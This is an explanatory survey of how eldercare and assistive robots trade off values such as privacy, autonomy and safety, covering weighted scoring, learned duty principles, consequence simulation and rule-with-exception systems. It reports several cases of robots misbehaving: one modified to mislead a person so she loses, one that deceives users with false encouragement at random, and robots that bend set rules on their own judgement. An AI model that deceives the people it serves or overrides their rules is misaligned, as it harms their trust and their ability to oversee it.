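Watching what a resident chooses is a poor substitute for asking her. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of a traveller who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona. The traveller may have preferred Lisbon, or may have had no preference and just had to go somewhere, and the choice alone doesn't show which. A robot that set its weights from the resident's past choices could mistake an arbitrary pick for a firm priority. According to the paper, though, a system with enough good data could learn to reproduce how people respond to hard choices.

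### Ties and flipping

Exact ties almost never occur when scores have several decimal places. A robot that uses strict ranking without a tolerance will therefore make nearly all its decisions on the resident's top-ranked value alone.

Under weighted scoring, a small change in an estimate can make the robot switch between behaviours with nearly equal scores. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, B leads A by only 0.02. If an extractor fan comes on and the robot lowers its estimate of B's oversight from 0.6 to 0.55, B's score drops to 0.61, below A's, and the robot goes in with its camera. When the fan stops, the robot comes out again. A floor can change the choice even more abruptly. If B's estimated oversight falls to 0.49, below the floor of 0.5, A is the only behaviour left, however much the resident values privacy.

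Philosophers have described a version of this problem that arises without noise. Someone who cannot rank a career in music against one in law might switch to a slightly worse legal job, then to a slightly worse musical one, and after more such switches end up far worse off, even though each choice seemed justified. One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that constant switching amounts to not choosing, and that a career only goes well if the person commits to it. Similarly, if a robot listening at a bathroom door keeps walking in and out, it provides neither privacy nor steady oversight.

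Designers can make a robot switch behaviours less readily by requiring a new behaviour to beat the current one by a clear margin, or by making the robot keep to a choice for a minimum time. With a margin of 0.05, the extractor fan would no longer cause the robot to go in. Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, faced the same difficulty with a four-legged robot that adjusts its own weights as it walks. They let it change the weights less often than it moves its legs and penalised abrupt changes during training, but relaxed the penalty when the robot's posture or commands were changing quickly. A care robot needs a similar exception so that it can respond to a cry from the bathroom before the minimum time is up.

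### Giving neglected values more urgency

The methods above treat each decision separately, but people often judge their care over a day or a week. In *No Pizza for You*, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017) developed a selection method that accounts for recent history. They used *belief-desire-intention agents*, programs that hold beliefs about their surroundings, goals ("desires"), and plans they have committed to ("intentions"). Such an agent often has several plans for the same goal, and the programmer typically decides which it tries first by listing them in order in a file.

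Their example is a robot that arranges a meal for an older person. It can offer toast, a frozen meal, pizza from a local shop, or pizza from a cheaper but less sustainable multinational. The programmer arranges the goals and plans in a tree and labels the plans with their effects on four values: desire, health, wealth and sustainability. Eating toast, for instance, takes 10 points off health.

Each value v has a target T(v) and a current level of satisfaction S(v), which falls over time if nothing serves it. It also has a salience, which is how relevant it is to the goal at hand. The current importance of the value is:

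importance(v) = salience(v) × (max{T(v) − S(v), 0})²

The robot picks the plans that leave the smallest total importance across all the values. This is still a weighted sum, but a value's importance rises steeply the further it falls below its target. A value 10 points short of its target adds 100 to the total, while one 40 points short adds 1,600. If a robot had watched a resident all morning, her privacy would be well below target by lunchtime. The robot would then be more likely to leave her alone in the afternoon, even though her stated priorities had not changed.

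Cranefield and colleagues tested the method with a standard solver, which found an answer in about a quarter of a second. In their first case all four values have equal salience and a target of 100, and the current levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. They report that local pizza is the best choice. Their own formula gives a different answer:

| Meal | Total importance left (lower is better) |
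|---|---|
| Frozen meal | 6,554 |
| Toast | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | 9,521 |
| Multinational pizza | 11,150 |

Pizza mainly serves desire, which is already above its target, and it costs money and slightly harms health. The published result is probably an error, perhaps in the starting levels, and it does not make the method unsound. But Cranefield and colleagues recommend values partly because they make a robot's decisions easy to explain, and if even the published example is wrong, a resident could hardly check this choice in her head.

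The formula suits meals and company better than it suits the risk of falling, because a value contributes nothing once it reaches its target. A robot that had watched the resident all morning might therefore treat oversight as satisfied just when a new medication made her dizzy, although earlier supervision does not prevent a later fall. The model also assumes that directly opposed values cannot both be important at once, but at the bathroom door they both are.

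Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, in *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures* (2018), point to this planner as a solution for a companion robot that has to respect its user's privacy and freedom of choice while following a doctor's care plan. The published planner treats health as one term in the sum, so a large enough shortfall in other values could outweigh the care plan. Designers who wanted to guarantee that the robot follows the plan would have to set a minimum for health or take it out of the sum, as they would for a safety function.

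*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that weighs values over a long run of activity. It gives an agent in a simulated home seven weighted values, such as achievement, stimulation and physical security. A language model proposes goals and a conventional planner works out the steps. The agent earns less each time it repeats a similar action, which stops it from cleaning the same table all day. An "achiever" that starts the day exhausted sleeps before it pursues achievement.

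The agent gained more total value than the best of four rival systems (17.1 against 11.9), but its behaviour matched its assigned priorities no better than theirs did (0.80 against 0.75 to 0.81). Because the agent lived alone, Zhang and colleagues merged caring for others and following rules into looking after the home, so the results are little evidence of how well it would serve a resident's values.

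### Building the trade-off into training

A robot cannot score a short list of options for every leg or wheel movement. Engineers often train these movements by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, usually in simulation, and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. They normally combine several rewards using weights fixed before training, so changing the weights means training again. In *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, they keep the rewards separate and must still choose whether to rank or weigh them.

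Ranking has proved difficult in reinforcement learning. Standard methods rely on the Bellman equation, which calculates an action's worth from its immediate reward and the worth of what can follow. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that this equation does not apply to the earlier ranking methods, which were therefore rules of thumb without guarantees, and that some could not reach the goal. They propose fixes and a new algorithm, but demonstrate them on benchmark problems, not on robots.

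Weighting is more developed than ranking. Engineers can train one controller on many different sets of weights and then supply the weights as an input while the robot is working. *AMOR* (2025) used this approach to tune the movements of simulated characters after training and transfer them to physical robots. *PROMO* (Mousa, Rachman and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a four-legged robot that trades off following commands, keeping steady and saving energy. Changing only the weights cut energy use by up to 30.4%, position error by up to 38.7% and the body's largest tilt by up to 59.0%, compared with a balanced setting.

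Mousa and colleagues let the operator adjust only those three objectives. Requirements for walking, such as posture and footstep timing, stayed fixed during training. The robot fell in 6% of difficult simulated trials with this design, and in up to 21.8% with alternative designs. This is some evidence for keeping the adjustable part small.

The weights were an imperfect control, though, because in simulation 33 of 100 settings produced behaviour that another setting dominated. Mousa and colleagues also kept the weights constant within each run, so they did not test the effect of changing them partway through.

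Namura and colleagues tested a robot that carries loose stacked boxes and adjusts the weights it gives to moving well and keeping the boxes steady, using only its sense of its own movement. It succeeded 85% of the time across eight real-world tasks, compared with 67.5% for a version with fixed weights. The robot can learn the right balance from whether the boxes arrive, because everyone wants them to. There is no such test for whether a robot gave a resident the right amount of privacy.

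*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes the system closest to a care robot. The system turns people's stated preferences into weights for a wheeled robot and treats avoiding collisions as non-negotiable. When the robot was asked to stay away from people, its average distance from them rose from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in an office and from 1.42 to 2.01 metres in a home kitchen.

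When asked for an efficient route in the kitchen, the robot took a shorter path, at 2.96 metres instead of 3.26, but its average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second, so the trip probably took more than twice as long. The robot also stayed 1.94 metres from people, almost as far as when they had asked it to keep away. Designers who offer residents a setting for one value therefore need to measure how it affects the others.

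## Choosing by learned principles or simulated consequences

Ranking and weighting both require someone to state the priorities first. Some researchers have instead built robots that learn a principle from cases ethicists have judged. Others have built robots that predict how each behaviour would affect people nearby and score the results.

Much of this work uses the *medication dilemma*, in which a robot reminds a resident to take her medicine and she does not take it. The robot can respect her decision, or it can tell somebody who may try to change her mind.

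### How the Andersons' robot reaches a decision

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, developed an eldercare robot with the roboticist Vincent Berenz. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes how it works. The robot can take six actions: charge its battery, remind the patient to take her medicine, engage her if she has not moved for some time, warn her that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or go back to waiting for a task ("seek task").

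Before each decision, the robot reduces its sensor readings and stored information to ten true-or-false perceptions, such as "low battery", "refused medication" and "ignored warning". A decision tree then scores every action on seven duties:

- keeping commitments
- staying ready for work
- avoiding harm to the patient
- doing her good
- not leaving her without interaction
- respecting her autonomy
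- preventing persistent immobility

A score of 2 means the action greatly satisfies the duty, and −2 means it greatly violates the duty. The decision tree comes from worked examples by the project's ethicist.

The scores change with the situation. In an example from Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, a reminder scores 1 on keeping commitments and is the preferred action. Once the robot has reminded the patient and she has refused, a further reminder scores −1 on the same duty. These are the scores after a refusal, when the battery is full:

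| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Every action scores 0 on the other two duties. Adding the scores with equal weights would not identify a single best action, because charging, warning and seeking a task would all total −1.

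The robot instead compares the actions in pairs, using a *principle* made up of ten clauses. Each clause u sets a lower limit uᵢ for every duty i. If dᵢ(a) is the score of action a on duty i, then a is preferable to b when at least one clause meets this condition:

dᵢ(a) − dᵢ(b) ≥ uᵢ for every duty i

A positive limit requires a gain on that duty, and a negative limit allows a loss. Warning and notifying differ only on autonomy, where warning is one degree better. One clause accepts an action that is at least as good as the alternative on every duty, and no clause favours notifying, so warning is the preferred action.

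Choosing between warning the patient and seeking a task involves a trade-off. Warning gains two degrees on avoiding harm and one on readiness, but loses two on doing good and one on autonomy. Another clause allows any loss of autonomy, and a loss of up to two degrees on doing good, in return for a gain of at least one degree on avoiding harm. It also limits losses on commitments and immobility, but there are none here. Warning is again preferred and ranks first, so the robot warns the patient. If she does not respond, it can then notify the overseer.

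The principle comes from a program called GenEth. Ethicists give it pairs of actions for which they agree on the relevant duties, the scores and the better action. GenEth starts with limits so low that the principle would approve anything, then raises some of them until the principle rejects every wrong answer in the examples and accepts every right one. The resulting principle also gives provisional answers for pairs that nobody has judged.

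In the Andersons' first demonstration, described in Scientific American, a humanoid Nao robot about 60 cm tall used such a principle to decide how often to remind a patient about her medicine. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes the later use of the fuller method in both a simulated robot and a real one. The Andersons test their principles by comparing the machine's choices with an ethicist's in the same dilemmas, which they call an Ethical Turing Test. A good result would show that the robot agrees with ethicists but leave open whether patients take their medicine or feel respected.

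### Harm as one duty among several

Poulsen and Burmeister would secure a patient's safety in advance, so that the robot doesn't have to make choices about it. The Andersons treat avoiding harm as one of the duties in the robot's principle, which means other duties can outweigh it.

In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson build on *prima facie duties*, which bind unless another duty overrides them. They argue that theories based on one absolute duty, such as utilitarianism or Kant's categorical imperative, have exceptions and miss much of what matters in real decisions. They want a robot to do good as well as avoid doing wrong. A robot that only checked whether actions were permissible would have no reason to fetch a book for a resident who can't reach it. Even choosing to stay awake uses energy and shortens the machine's life, so they would have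 the robot weigh all its significant actions against each other.

Their imagined care-home robot, ETHEL, shows why they want the importance of avoiding harm to vary. ETHEL reminds a resident to take a medicine that will make him more comfortable, but he is busy talking and says he will take it later. ETHEL accepts this, because his autonomy outweighs a small benefit. By the second reminder, a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. When he ignores ETHEL again, avoiding harm outweighs his autonomy and ETHEL tells a nurse.

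Under one of the learned principle's ten clauses, the robot prefers any action that does at least two degrees better at preventing persistent immobility, however much worse it does at avoiding harm, as long as it does not do too much worse on commitments or doing good. This may well be sensible, since a patient who has not moved for hours could need help urgently. But the clause was learned from training cases, and a care-home manager who wanted to know when the robot would accept harm to a patient would have to work through all ten clauses. If the robot instead had a fixed minimum for avoiding harm, she would need to check only that number.

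But the duties do not cover everything people mean by safety. The six actions are high-level tasks, and none of them controls the brakes. A designer could use the Andersons' principle to choose between warning and notifying while a separate safety layer kept the robot from hitting anyone.

The Andersons rely on agreement among ethicists, which they expect to be common because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. Where ethicists cannot agree, the Andersons think it would be unwise to let such robots operate at all.

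This leaves the resident with little influence over the trade-off. Warning reduces her autonomy by one degree however much she minds being reported, so the robot treats two residents the same if it perceives the same things about them. Her doctor may have more say. In the replies to critics that Poulsen and colleagues collected, the Andersons discuss an older person who asks for a fourth glass of wine. They say the robot should refuse the wine and contact the doctor if the doctor has asked to hear about heavy drinking because it could signal depression or interact with a drug.

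### Predicting what each behaviour would do

Alan Winfield and his colleagues gave their robots a *consequence engine*, a simulator inside the robot that predicts the result of each available action. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* gives a practical reason for this, which is that a robot can estimate consequences with a simulation, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues.

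Winfield, Blum and Liu, in *Towards an ethical robot*, tested the idea in 2014 with e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One e-puck had the consequence engine, and others stood in for people who might fall into a hole. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains that each action's score was a weighted sum based on how near it took the robot to its goal, whether it endangered the robot, whether it endangered a "human", and how close it brought the robot to the "humans". The robot would leave its route and risk colliding with a "human" to keep it out of the hole, but the robot itself never fell in.

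With two humans in danger at once, the robot sometimes wavered between them. It kept repeating its simulations, so a small movement by either human could probably reverse a close decision. A weighted score has the same weakness when a fan comes on outside a bathroom door, but in a rescue the delay could mean that neither person is saved. Winfield (2014) called the robot "minimally ethical" and did not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical.

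Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used two Nao robots in an arena measuring 3 by 2.5 metres. One robot stood in for a human, and the other had the simulator. Two tables marked possible destinations, and the experimenters designated one as dangerous. Four overhead cameras tracked both robots 30 times a second.

The helper worked through the same steps about once a second:

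1. It inferred which table the human was heading for from the direction of her gaze.
2. It listed up to five places it could go: the two tables and three points along her predicted path. It dropped any point it could not reach before she did.
3. It simulated each option, assuming that both robots walked in straight lines and stopped if they came within half a metre of each other.
4. It scored each predicted result and overrode its current goal if one option was clearly better.

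The score gave priority to the human's safety, which was rated from near 0 beside the dangerous table to near 1 further away. If an option left her safety rating at 0.75 or below, the option's score was based only on that rating and equal to it. With the published settings, a rating that low means she would end up within about 36 cm of the danger. Otherwise the score depended on the helper's own safety and on whether it obeyed her orders, with obedience counting for more.

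Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments and plotted five trials of each. In the first, the helper robot was heading for the dangerous table but turned towards the safe one instead. In the second, the human ordered it to go to the dangerous table, and it went. In the third, the human walked towards danger, and the helper cut across her path and stopped her, although this took it closer to the danger than she was. The fourth was the same, except that she had ordered the helper to go to the other table. It stopped her first and then carried out the order.

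The experiments show that one scoring rule can produce all four behaviours on real machines. They are weaker evidence that the rule would protect a person, because the "human" was programmed to stop whenever the helper came close, whereas a resident might walk round it. The helper was also more than twice as fast as the "human" (0.08 metres per second against 0.03), and overhead cameras located everyone.

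To avoid needless switching, the helper enforced the best option only if it scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best. If two people were in equal danger, saving one would score almost the same as saving the other, so neither option would clear the margin and the robot might carry on with what it was doing. A rule for breaking such ties would have to commit the robot to one rescue.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) then reported a more troubling result in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. They gave a Nao robot the task of helping a human choose the right one of two buttons, and it pointed to the correct button when she went for the wrong one. A small change to how the robot scored outcomes made it compete with her, or mislead her so that she lost, because a robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will hurt her.

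Vanderelst and Winfield therefore doubt that it is wise to put ethical decision-making into real safety-critical robots. They worry about dishonest manufacturers, hackers, and users or engineers who choose bad settings. To guard against bad settings, they recommend giving users no ethical settings to adjust. That would also rule out the value priority list, which seems too strict if the list can only change whether a robot knocks. The recommendation is much more convincing for settings that decide whether the robot tries to prevent an injury.

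### Bending rules to suit a character

Rajitha Ramanayake and Vivek Nallur of University College Dublin start from the settings that Vanderelst and Winfield distrust. *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2022) describes seven situations that a care home could use to examine a robot before buying it. They found no evidence at the time that commercial care robots could reason ethically.

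One of the seven resembles the case of the resident at risk of falling. A monitoring robot follows a patient to her bathroom, and she tells it not to come in. It could go in anyway or stay out until she appears. A more sophisticated robot could wait for as long as she normally takes plus some allowance, then go in to check and call a carer if necessary. It could wait less for someone who has fallen before. This adds an option to the three considered earlier, although she may object to a robot that follows her instruction only for a limited time.

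In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) built a simulated robot for a version of the medication dilemma. The resident postpones a reminder, then acknowledges it, but does not take the medicine. The robot can report this to a care worker at once, record it for a later review, or remind her again.

The robot has two fixed rules. It must not disobey the resident, and it must report her if she acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine. If it followed the second rule strictly, it would call a care worker over a single missed painkiller. Ramanayake and Nallur therefore let the robot break a rule when doing so would benefit someone. They call this *pro-social rule bending*.

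Two checks limit when the robot can break a rule. It first looks up the three most similar cases in a store of judgements by a practitioner with more than ten years' experience in elder care. If these cases support breaking the rule, the robot checks whether the result fits its *character*, which consists of three settings: how much it favours autonomy, how much it favours wellbeing, and how much risk it will accept. The more it favours a value, the smaller the gain in that value needed to justify breaking a rule. The cases can also lead it to reject an action that the rules permit.

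The approach borrows from *virtue ethics*, which judges conduct by the character behind it and holds that people learn to act well by observing good examples. Here the examples are the practitioner's cases.

Ramanayake and Nallur tested four robot characters on six cases each, varying how much the medicine mattered and whether the resident had already missed doses. All four robots alerted a care worker at the first broken promise in three cases: the two with a vital medicine such as insulin, and the one in which the resident had already missed two doses of something like blood pressure tablets. Even the robot that most favoured autonomy did not bend the rule in these cases, because the practitioner's cases supported the rule.

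The robot's character affected what it did when less was at stake. When the medicine was a painkiller and the resident had missed no doses, a robot that favoured autonomy and accepted risk reminded her again and eventually just recorded the matter. One that favoured wellbeing also reminded her, but called a care worker after she broke her word a second time. A third favoured autonomy but accepted very little risk, so it kept reminding her rather than just recording the matter.

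That third result is awkward, because nagging is an odd way to respect someone's autonomy. The robot with moderate settings also gave another reminder when the resident had already missed two painkillers, because it had rejected recording as bad for her wellbeing and calling a care worker as bad for her autonomy. When each check can only rule options out, the robot may be left with a behaviour that nobody would have chosen.

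Two ethicists rated the robots' behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Their 48 ratings average 4.1. The only rating below 3 was for the moderate robot's repeated reminders. The same ethicist gave the cautious robot a 3 for doing the same thing in the same case.

The ethicists took into account each robot's character, its rules and the practitioner's opinion, so their ratings partly measure whether the robot acted in character. The second ethicist marked down two autonomy-focused robots for calling a care worker when the resident had missed several doses of an important medicine, expecting such robots to override the expert. That is a reasonable view of consistency, but a family might prefer a robot that calls a care worker in that situation.

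The three settings are also coarse. Ramanayake and Nallur point out that no combination would make the robot call a care worker promptly about a missed painkiller but only record a missed blood pressure tablet. A resident could have good reasons for wanting this, such as severe pain and a doctor who has told her that the tablets hardly matter. Ramanayake and Nallur did not intend the simulated system for real use. They also imagine a care home choosing the robot's character to suit its standards, so the system would still need a way to take account of an individual resident's wishes.

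### Copying people's judgements case by case

Other researchers rely more on stored cases. Chen, Arkin and colleagues designed a robot that helps an older adult practise sorting pills (*Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*). If she does badly and gets frustrated, the robot can tell her the truth or offer false encouragement to keep her going.

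Chen and colleagues collected answers from 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts in early 2020. The public's answers form one set of cases, called "folk morality". The experts' answers form five more, one each for utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics. An operator chooses a set in advance. The robot then finds the case that matches the person's performance (acceptable or poor) and mood (calm or frustrated), and acts on it.

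Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) report on the surveys in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*. The public was wary of deceiving an older adult who was sorting pills badly, and most of the frameworks also leaned against it. This is reassuring, since a person who wrongly believes she can sort her pills may take the wrong ones.

The robot picks at random, with probabilities taken from the survey, rather than following the majority. If 30% of respondents would deceive her, the robot deceives her about three times in ten. This reproduces the spread of opinion in the survey, but few respondents would have recommended leaving the decision to chance. A resident who got honest feedback on Monday and false praise on Tuesday for the same mistake would also find it hard to know when to believe the robot. Taking the most common answer would avoid this but would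 ignore the minority.

When Chen and colleagues described the design, they still planned to test the robot with people. The surveys show what people think a robot should do in a described situation, but not how an older adult reacts when the robot does it.

### Explanations, unforeseen cases and computing time

These robots differ in what they could tell a resident who asks why they acted. The Andersons' robot could not originally explain its actions. Liao and colleagues added a method that treats the actions as competing arguments and finds the one that defeats the others. With this method, the robot can state, for example, that avoiding one degree of harm justified losing one degree of autonomy. But it would not explain the scores themselves, such as why waiting for another task is scored as good for the resident. Liao and colleagues had also not yet connected the clauses to the cases from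 which they were learned.

Ramanayake and Nallur's robot can report the rule it broke, the value it was trying to serve and the cases it relied on, so staff can find and correct a misleading case. A consequence engine is probably best at answering "what would you have done if I had fallen?", because it can simulate that situation and report the result. Its answer could still mislead the person asking if its predictions were wrong.

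The Andersons' principle can compare any two sets of duty scores, even in unforeseen cases, but the robot detects only what its ten perceptions cover, and none of them records that a patient is in the bathroom. Sometimes one clause favours the first action and another favours the second, and then the principle gives no reason to prefer either. Stored cases have a similar limit, because a search for the three nearest cases always returns three, even if none is much like the current situation.

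Simulation works better in an unfamiliar room, because the robot can predict paths that nobody listed beforehand, but it predicts the behaviour of unfamiliar people poorly. The Nao's simulation used a simple model in which a person walks straight to one of two tables. Predicting whether a dizzy resident will sit down, hold the rail or fall is much harder.

Any of these methods can go wrong if the robot misjudges a person's intentions. In *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) imagine a resident with breathing problems who keeps asking for his bag. The robot concludes that he wants cigarettes and refuses, but they acknowledge that he may only want his phone. In their proposal, which they had not implemented, the robot offers alternatives such as chewing gum or a talk with a nurse. It would be better for the robot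 to first ask him what is in the bag.

Applying a learned principle takes less computing time than simulating consequences. Comparing six actions in both directions takes at most 2,100 simple checks (30 ordered pairs, ten clauses and seven duties), which any modern processor can do almost instantly. Simulation time grows with the number of options and the detail of the model. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the e-puck evaluated every possible action on a grid, while the later Nao sampled only a few. Sampling fewer actions speeds up the decision, but the robot may never consider the best one.

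The Nao made one decision a second and moved at most 8 cm between decisions. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers about a metre in that time. Vanderelst and Winfield handled collisions outside the simulator, with a simpler process that stopped either robot when it came within half a metre of the other. Although their design weighs human safety in its scores, the most urgent safety function ran separately.

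### Systems built since 2024

Ramanayake and Nallur's 2024 robot exists only in simulation, but companion robots now do parts of the same job in people's homes. Berlinger et al. (2026) describe ElliQ, a tabletop companion robot that can keep track of a user's medicines on its own and notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell. Its designers have barred it from accessing the user's financial data, even if the user asks it to.

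ElliQ leaves some matters open to choice and allows no choice on others, as does the wheeled robot that Sethuraman and colleagues described in 2026. The Andersons' approach differs in using a single principle.

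## Choosing by rules with exceptions

Designers can also write rules for what a robot should do in each kind of situation and list the exceptions. Alejandro Rosas proposed a similar method for healthcare robots. Newer versions attach exceptions to each rule in a fixed order, and software checks the rules against one another before the robot starts work.

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes *SLEEC rules*, named for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they draw on. A SLEEC rule has the form "when this happens, do that, unless this other condition holds". The "unless" clause is a *defeater*, which cancels the usual response and may replace it with another.

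### From principles to rules

A principle such as dignity is too general for a robot to act on. Townsend and colleagues turn principles into rules in five stages. Their example is a robot that helps people get dressed. Designers and the people they consult identify the principles that apply, match them to the robot's capabilities, and write simple rules. They then look for concerns these rules raise, resolve the conflicts they can, and add exceptions to the rules.

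In adult care, the principle of dignity might lead to rules such as addressing a resident by her preferred title and letting her make her own tea if she has said she wants to. Even one principle can lead to rules that conflict. For example, leaving doors open makes it easier for a resident to move around, but she may want the door closed while she dresses.

The robot also needs something it can detect, which Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) call a *proxy* in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*. A robot has no sensor for autonomy, but it can ask a person whether she agrees to a call for help and recognise her answer. If a rule needs a capability that the robot lacks, the designers have to add it or change the rule. Calinescu and colleagues think a project should stop if the designers can do neither.

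Townsend and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. They expect discussion to settle some disagreements but accept that it may sharpen others, and that people may have to live with some deep moral conflicts.

### The curtain rule

Their best-known example concerns a resident who asks a robot to open her curtains:

- When she asks, the robot opens the curtains,
- unless she is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and tells her why,
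- unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

The basic rule respects her wishes, and the first exception protects her privacy. The second puts her distress ahead of that privacy.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) translates rules with exceptions into ordinary logic, beginning with those that use "unless". "The robot opens the curtains unless she is undressed" means that the robot opens them if she is dressed. It suggests that the curtains otherwise stay closed, but a speaker could add "and if she is undressed, it depends" without contradiction. A clause beginning with "in which case" specifies what the robot does when she is undressed.

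Let a mean that she asks, d that she is dressed and h that she is highly distressed. Let o be an obligation to open the curtains, n an obligation not to open them, and s an obligation to explain. The rule becomes:

(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". This covers every combination:

| She asks | Dressed | Highly distressed | What the robot must do |
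|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Open the curtains |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Open the curtains |
| Yes | No | No | Leave them closed and explain |
| Yes | No | Yes | Open the curtains |
| No | Either | Either | Nothing under this rule |

The same translation works for a rule of any length. If C₀ is the trigger, C₁ to Cₙ are the exceptions in order, and O₀ to Oₙ are the matching responses, then:

- C₀ and not C₁ → O₀
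- C₀ and C₁ and not C₂ → O₁
- and so on, until C₀ and C₁ and … and Cₙ → Oₙ

The robot checks the exceptions in order and stops at the first one that does not hold. A later exception therefore overrides an earlier one, but only if all the earlier ones hold too. If a programmer copied the curtain rule line by line into an ordinary "if, else if" chain, the robot would open the curtains when she asked, without checking whether she was dressed.

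Designers settle the value conflict in advance when they choose the order. The robot still has to find out at run time which conditions hold, but it does not weigh the values against each other. A resident's preferences can affect the result only if the designers made them one of the conditions.

Troquard and colleagues ran the curtain rule in standard logic-programming software and got the expected answers. In the worst case, the time needed to work out what a set of rules requires grows very quickly with the size of the set. This hardly affects one rule with three conditions, but it could slow down a robot with hundreds of rules.

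### Finding conflicts before the robot is deployed

Lawyers, doctors and ethicists may each write sensible rules that do not work together. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, list five problems that software can look for:

- **Vacuous conflict:** following one rule always means breaking another.
- **Situational conflict:** two rules clash, but only in certain situations.
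- **Redundancy:** other rules already require what this one does.
- **Insufficiency:** the rules allow something that people wanted to prevent.
- **Over-restrictiveness:** the rules stop the robot from doing a job it is meant to do.

Engineers use two main methods to find conflicts between rules. The first models each rule as a process in which time advances in discrete steps, then searches for a sequence of events in which two rules cannot both be obeyed. The second, used in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), translates the whole set of rules into first-order logic, checks whether any sequence of events could satisfy them all, and highlights the rules that cause a conflict.

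A situational conflict is easy to miss when checking rules by hand. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a body sensor network that monitors a patient's health. One rule requires the system to notify a caregiver if the patient asks it to stop monitoring her vital signs while her health risk is high. Another rule blocks that notification if she has asked for privacy and has not agreed to let the system alert anyone.

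Each rule works when tested alone, but the rules conflict when a high-risk patient asks for privacy and for monitoring to stop at the same time, much as Louis's instruction conflicted with his family's wish to hear about his falls. The software can detect this conflict but cannot determine which rule should take priority. Designers could allow the notification only when the patient's life is in danger, or always honor her refusal. Either change would remove the conflict and pass a checker.

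Silva Junior and colleagues also distinguish hard from soft ethics, counting safety as hard and privacy as soft. If the notification counts as safety, privacy should never have been able to block it. But the two rules have the same standing in the rule set, and neither is marked as protected.

In another case from the same system, a patient restricts her consent while the sensors are tracking her outdoors. The system's engineer explained that switching the sensors off would compromise the whole system. The engineer and two experts in software requirements agreed to make the data anonymous, change how the system transmits them, and drop the rule that restricted outdoor tracking. The rules no longer conflict, but they may still serve the patient poorly, because the sensors go on collecting her data after she has withdrawn part of her consent, and no patient took part in the session.

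### The ALMI robot's emergency calls

ALMI is a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps its user cook pasta and can call for help in an emergency. Calinescu and colleagues use three of its rules to show how checking works:

1. At mealtimes, tell the user within 10 minutes, unless she is occupied, in which case remind her later.
2. When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
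3. When someone is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless she does not agree, in which case do not call for four minutes.

Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and half a minute later the smoke alarm goes off. Rule 2 requires a call within two and a half minutes of the fall. Rule 3 forbids any call until four minutes have passed, so the robot must break one of these rules.

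Calinescu and colleagues resolve this conflict by shortening the ban to one minute. They describe the change as a cut from three minutes, although the ban in their printed rule lasts four. The conflict occurs with either length. Any ban shorter than two minutes would remove it, because the robot would always have time to call between the end of the ban and the fire deadline.

The repair makes the rules consistent, but if the alarm sounds just after a fall, the robot may still have to wait most of a minute before reporting a fire. The shorter ban also protects the user's refusal for less time after every fall, including the great majority in which nothing is burning. An exception for the smoke alarm would solve both problems. Calinescu and colleagues say that the smoke alarm should take priority when the robot is running, but their revised rule does not include such an exception.

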